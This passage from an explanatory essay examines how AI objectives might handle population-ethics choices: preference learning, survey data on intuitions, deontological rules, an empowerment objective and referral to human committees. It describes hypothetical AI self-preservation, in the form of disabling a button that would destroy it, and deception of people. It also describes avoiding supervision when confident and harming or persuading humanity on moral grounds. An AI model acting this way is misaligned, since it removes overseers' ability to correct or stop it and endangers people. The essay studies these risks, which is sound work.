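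Suppose supervisors compare populations A, A+ and Z two at a time. 80% prefer A+ to A, 90% prefer Z to A+, and 60% prefer A to Z. No set of scores can match all three majorities. A standard method chooses scores so that a larger gap between two populations' scores predicts a larger majority. If each pair comes up equally often, the method ranks Z first, then A+, then A, which overrules the 60% who preferred A to Z. If supervisors compare A with Z ten times as often as the other pairs, it ranks A first, then Z, then A+, which overrules the 80% who preferred A+ to A. The designers therefore determine which moral judgement is overruled when they choose how often to ask about each pair, perhaps without anyone noticing.

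The scores also hide the conflict. If the three majorities were the same size and each pair came up equally often, the scores would all be equal, and the system would treat a serious disagreement as indifference.

### How people compare populations

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) studied the judgements that such a system would learn from. Its nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in total, tested whether people give happiness and suffering equal weight, whether they care about total or average welfare, and whether they think creating a new person is morally neutral.

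Caviola and colleagues found that participants considered it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. This is evidence against objectives that count only existing people, at least as a summary of public opinion. It also counts against the intuition, behind Broome's argument, that adding a person with a decent life makes the world neither better nor worse.

Participants preferred populations with higher total welfare and those with higher average welfare. They even judged it preferable to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average. For example, if a thousand people each have a welfare of −100, adding another thousand at −80 raises the average to −90, although the total falls from −100,000 to −180,000. Parfit invented a case like this as an objection to the average view, but many people seem, at least initially, to share the judgement he thought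 absurd.

Participants preferred the better total more strongly when the experimenters prompted them to reflect. A system trained on quick answers would therefore learn a different objective from one trained on considered answers. Designers might reasonably prefer the considered answers, but they would have to decide how much reflection is enough. More reflection might also introduce people to the Repugnant Conclusion and weaken some people's preference for the better total.

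People seem to require far more happiness than suffering before they will create a world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes research by Caviola and colleagues that asked people what ratio of happy to unhappy lives they would need before pressing a button to create a new world. The average answer was about 100 to 1. A system that learned this ratio would not found a settlement if it predicted that more than about 1% of the inhabitants would be unhappy. But a minority who gave enormous numbers could have raised the average, so it may not describe a typical participant. The Center also campaigns for giving priority to suffering.

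In his summary of two expert evaluations for The Unjournal, David Reinstein calls the research a strong start but wants follow-up work before anyone draws confident conclusions about people's intuitions. Designing an objective from those intuitions is also difficult because people can sincerely hold several judgements that no ranking can satisfy together, and a survey that records each judgement separately doesn't show which ones they would give up.

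### Forced choices

A person who is torn between two populations still has to pick one if the training procedure demands an answer. Benavoli and colleagues model such a person as having two aims and weighing them slightly differently each time. Suppose A is better than Z by 10 on the quality of lives, while Z is better by 8 on total welfare. With equal weights, A leads by 1. But if the weight on quality varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls below 0.44 about 29% of the time, and the person then picks Z. If A were instead better by 1 on both aims, they would choose A every time.

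In both cases A has the same average lead, but a learner that assumes a single aim will treat the first person as someone who makes mistakes. If it keeps only its best estimate of what they want, it then never gains by deferring to them. Benavoli and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary noise in 1,000 simulations, each giving the learner 30 noisy choices to study. The learner that kept only a best estimate never deferred to the person, as their theory predicts.

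One criticism of current alignment procedures is that they are "flawed from the start" because they force people to choose. This seems too strong a claim about every such procedure, since a learner that models its own uncertainty may still defer to a person who appears to make mistakes. The size of the effect also depends on how people actually choose when they are torn, and the varying weight is an assumption. But the criticism is important for population choices, where being torn is common and doesn't suggest that someone has reasoned badly.

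Their remedy is to let people answer that two options are incomparable. The learner then estimates a separate score for each aim and leaves options unranked when the scores rank them differently. In their model, if the learner defers to a person who is torn, that person keeps the existing arrangement. This may be harmless in one of their examples, where an assistant suggests a different way to handle a customer's refund. But if a system creates digital minds and the person is torn about every proposal, they will approve none of them and no new minds will exist.

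### Rules that forbid certain actions

Designers could instead give a system rules about what it may do, such as never killing anyone and never creating a person who is likely to suffer. This resembles deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and permissions rather than the value of outcomes. Many deontological rules forbid harm, which makes deontology look like a promising basis for safe AI, but D’Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that several standard versions could make a powerful AI dangerous.

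One popular version holds that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a benefit of the same size. Creating a person causes all the pains and pleasures of their life, so on this view it is permissible only if the pleasures are far greater. Suppose a life contains 100 units of pleasure and 20 of pain, which gives it a welfare of 80. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, creating that person scores −100 and is forbidden, even though they would be very glad to be alive.

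Philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have shown how a similar argument could rule out almost every action. Even a short car journey can change when other people conceive their children, and so which children exist. The driver partly causes whatever harm those children suffer or do. If the driver had stayed at home, other children would also have suffered, but the driver would only have allowed that harm. Many deontologists think allowing harm is less serious than causing it, which makes doing as little as possible the safest course. Mogensen and MacAskill present this as a challenge to deontologists, not as advice. D'Alessandro endorses a reply by Charlotte Unruh, who holds that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the action doesn't raise anybody's risk of harm.

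An AI that accepted such arguments might only refuse to help with births. Most deontologists think each agent should keep its own hands clean, so the system would have no licence to kill people to stop them having children. D’Alessandro describes two ways it could still be dangerous:

- It might expect people to use it to create 10²³ digital minds. Some philosophers think an agent should commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing a much larger one later, and disabling ten billion humans could count as the smaller wrong.
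- It might persuade people to stop having children. Few theories forbid honest persuasion, and a system with superhuman persuasive ability might need to convince only a small group of leaders.

These scenarios assume a very capable system that does whatever its moral theory recommends. Most people who learned that their favourite moral theory recommended extinction would start to doubt the theory, and D'Alessandro worries that we can't rely on an AI to do the same.

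D'Alessandro thinks that adding absolute prohibitions, the obvious solution, is harder than it looks because almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm. A rule against any such chance would leave the system unable to act. A rule that allows risks below some threshold mishandles risks that build up, just as ignoring tiny probabilities does. If the limit is a 1% risk of creating a miserable life, a system may approve a thousand births one at a time, each with a 0.9% risk, which would produce nine miserable lives on average. If it treats the thousand births as one plan, the risk of at least one miserable life is over 99.9%, and the rule forbids them all.

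A threshold also gives no guidance when every option breaks the rule. D'Alessandro's example is a forced choice between a thousand deaths and human extinction, where the system must be able to tell which is worse. Once designers add that ability, they are ranking outcomes again, and some of those outcomes will contain different people. Rules work better for a narrow system. Embryo-ranking software that is allowed to score only the chance of pregnancy, for example, has few ways to cause a disaster while following its instructions.

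### An objective based on human power

Another approach gives the system a score to maximise but leaves welfare out of it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that a system should protect and increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. The system doesn't need to know anyone's actual goals. It estimates how likely each person would be to achieve each of many possible goals, and combines the results into a measure of power in bits. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of eight goals has 3 bits of power, since 8 is 2³.

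If people have power I₁, I₂ and so on, the score for everyone at a given moment is

−log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …),

where ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ at 3, taking away one person's last bit of power is always a loss, even if seven other people who had one bit each become as powerful as possible. The system then combines these scores over time and uncertainty, and favours actions that lead to higher results without always choosing the highest.

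Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of conditions, one of which is that adding a person with unlimited power leaves the score unchanged. They include this condition so that the score focuses on people who lack power. But it also means that adding anyone with limited power lowers the score, unless the newcomer gives other people enough extra power to compensate. The formula works like a critical-level view with an infinitely high critical level, on which every real person counts as a loss.

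Whether the system would act on this depends on whom it includes in the sum. The table starts with ten people who have 3 bits each and sets ξ at 1. It assumes that anyone included who is dead or not yet born has 0 bits.

| Who is included | What happens | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at the time | An eleventh person is born with 3 bits | −0.32 | −0.46 |
| People alive at the time | One of the ten dies | −0.32 | −0.17 |
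| The original ten, alive or dead | One of the ten dies | −0.32 | −1.09 |
| The original ten and one possible person | The possible person is born with 3 bits | −1.17 | −0.46 |

If the sum covers only the living, a death can improve the score. A fixed list of the original ten people prevents this, but it leaves out everyone born later. Including possible people makes each birth an improvement, and the designers must then decide which of the countless possible people to include. Even a single birth or death raises these problems of population ethics if the system can influence it, whereas Heitzig and Potham expect them to arise in very large contexts, as they do for welfare.

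The objective does lead to some useful behaviour. In one example, a person orders one of two actions but makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. Acting on the first order gives the person a score of about 0.89 for getting what they want. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.96, and asking twice lowers it slightly. The system would therefore ask once before doing something it couldn't undo.

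But the system would not always leave people with the final say. Heitzig and Potham find that it would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. They also warn that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped those people achieve their goals.

### Referring decisions to people

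The simplest way to leave population choices to people is to have the system stop and ask. D'Alessandro gives several reasons to put safety first when it conflicts with what an AI judges to be moral. One is that safety measures can usually be reversed, while extinction cannot. Another is that we are unlikely to be almost certain that an AI has the correct principles and applies them properly. He also discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought humans would be right to resist them out of something like loyalty to their own kind. On that view, people would be justified in keeping control of decisions about humanity's future even if a machine would judge better.

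Asking people takes time, and a confident system gains little from it. In the earlier example of a plan worth 10 if people want it and −10 if they don't, asking someone who always answers correctly adds 4 to the expected value when the system is 60% sure, but only 0.1 when it is 99% sure. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking lowers its score at all, a system with no uncertainty will always avoid supervision, even by a perfectly rational person. They advise people who value their role as supervisors not to penalise the system for asking. Even without a penalty, people still have to spend time reading the questions.

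The same theorems apply to the people who answer as to the system. Eckersley notes that humans often miss important ethical principles and can easily make chains of decisions with bad consequences. Suppose a committee compares populations two at a time and prefers A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z. If the system first asks it to choose between A and A+, and then between the winner and Z, the committee ends up with Z. Starting with A+ and Z leads to A, and starting with A and Z leads to A+. A system that refers every decision to people can therefore determine the outcome by choosing the order of its questions.

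The committee could insist on seeing all three populations at once, but it would then have to decide which of its judgements to abandon. Still, it has advantages over a system that maximises a score. It can notice that it is heading towards Z, ask for advice and change its mind, and it doesn't have to apply today's answer to every similar case in future. These advantages depend on the committee having enough time to think about each case properly.

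People who don't yet exist can't take part. The committee could appoint someone to speak for them, but which people will exist depends on its decision. In a choice between A and Z, an advocate for the people who would exist only under Z might argue for Z, since their lives would be worth living, while an advocate for those who would exist only under A might argue for A. To decide how many advocates to appoint and how much weight to give each, the committee would again have to decide how to compare populations.

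Since inaction also affects who exists, the designers must choose in advance what happens while the committee deliberates. A program that creates a thousand digital minds an hour will create 720,000 more if it keeps running during 30 days of discussion.
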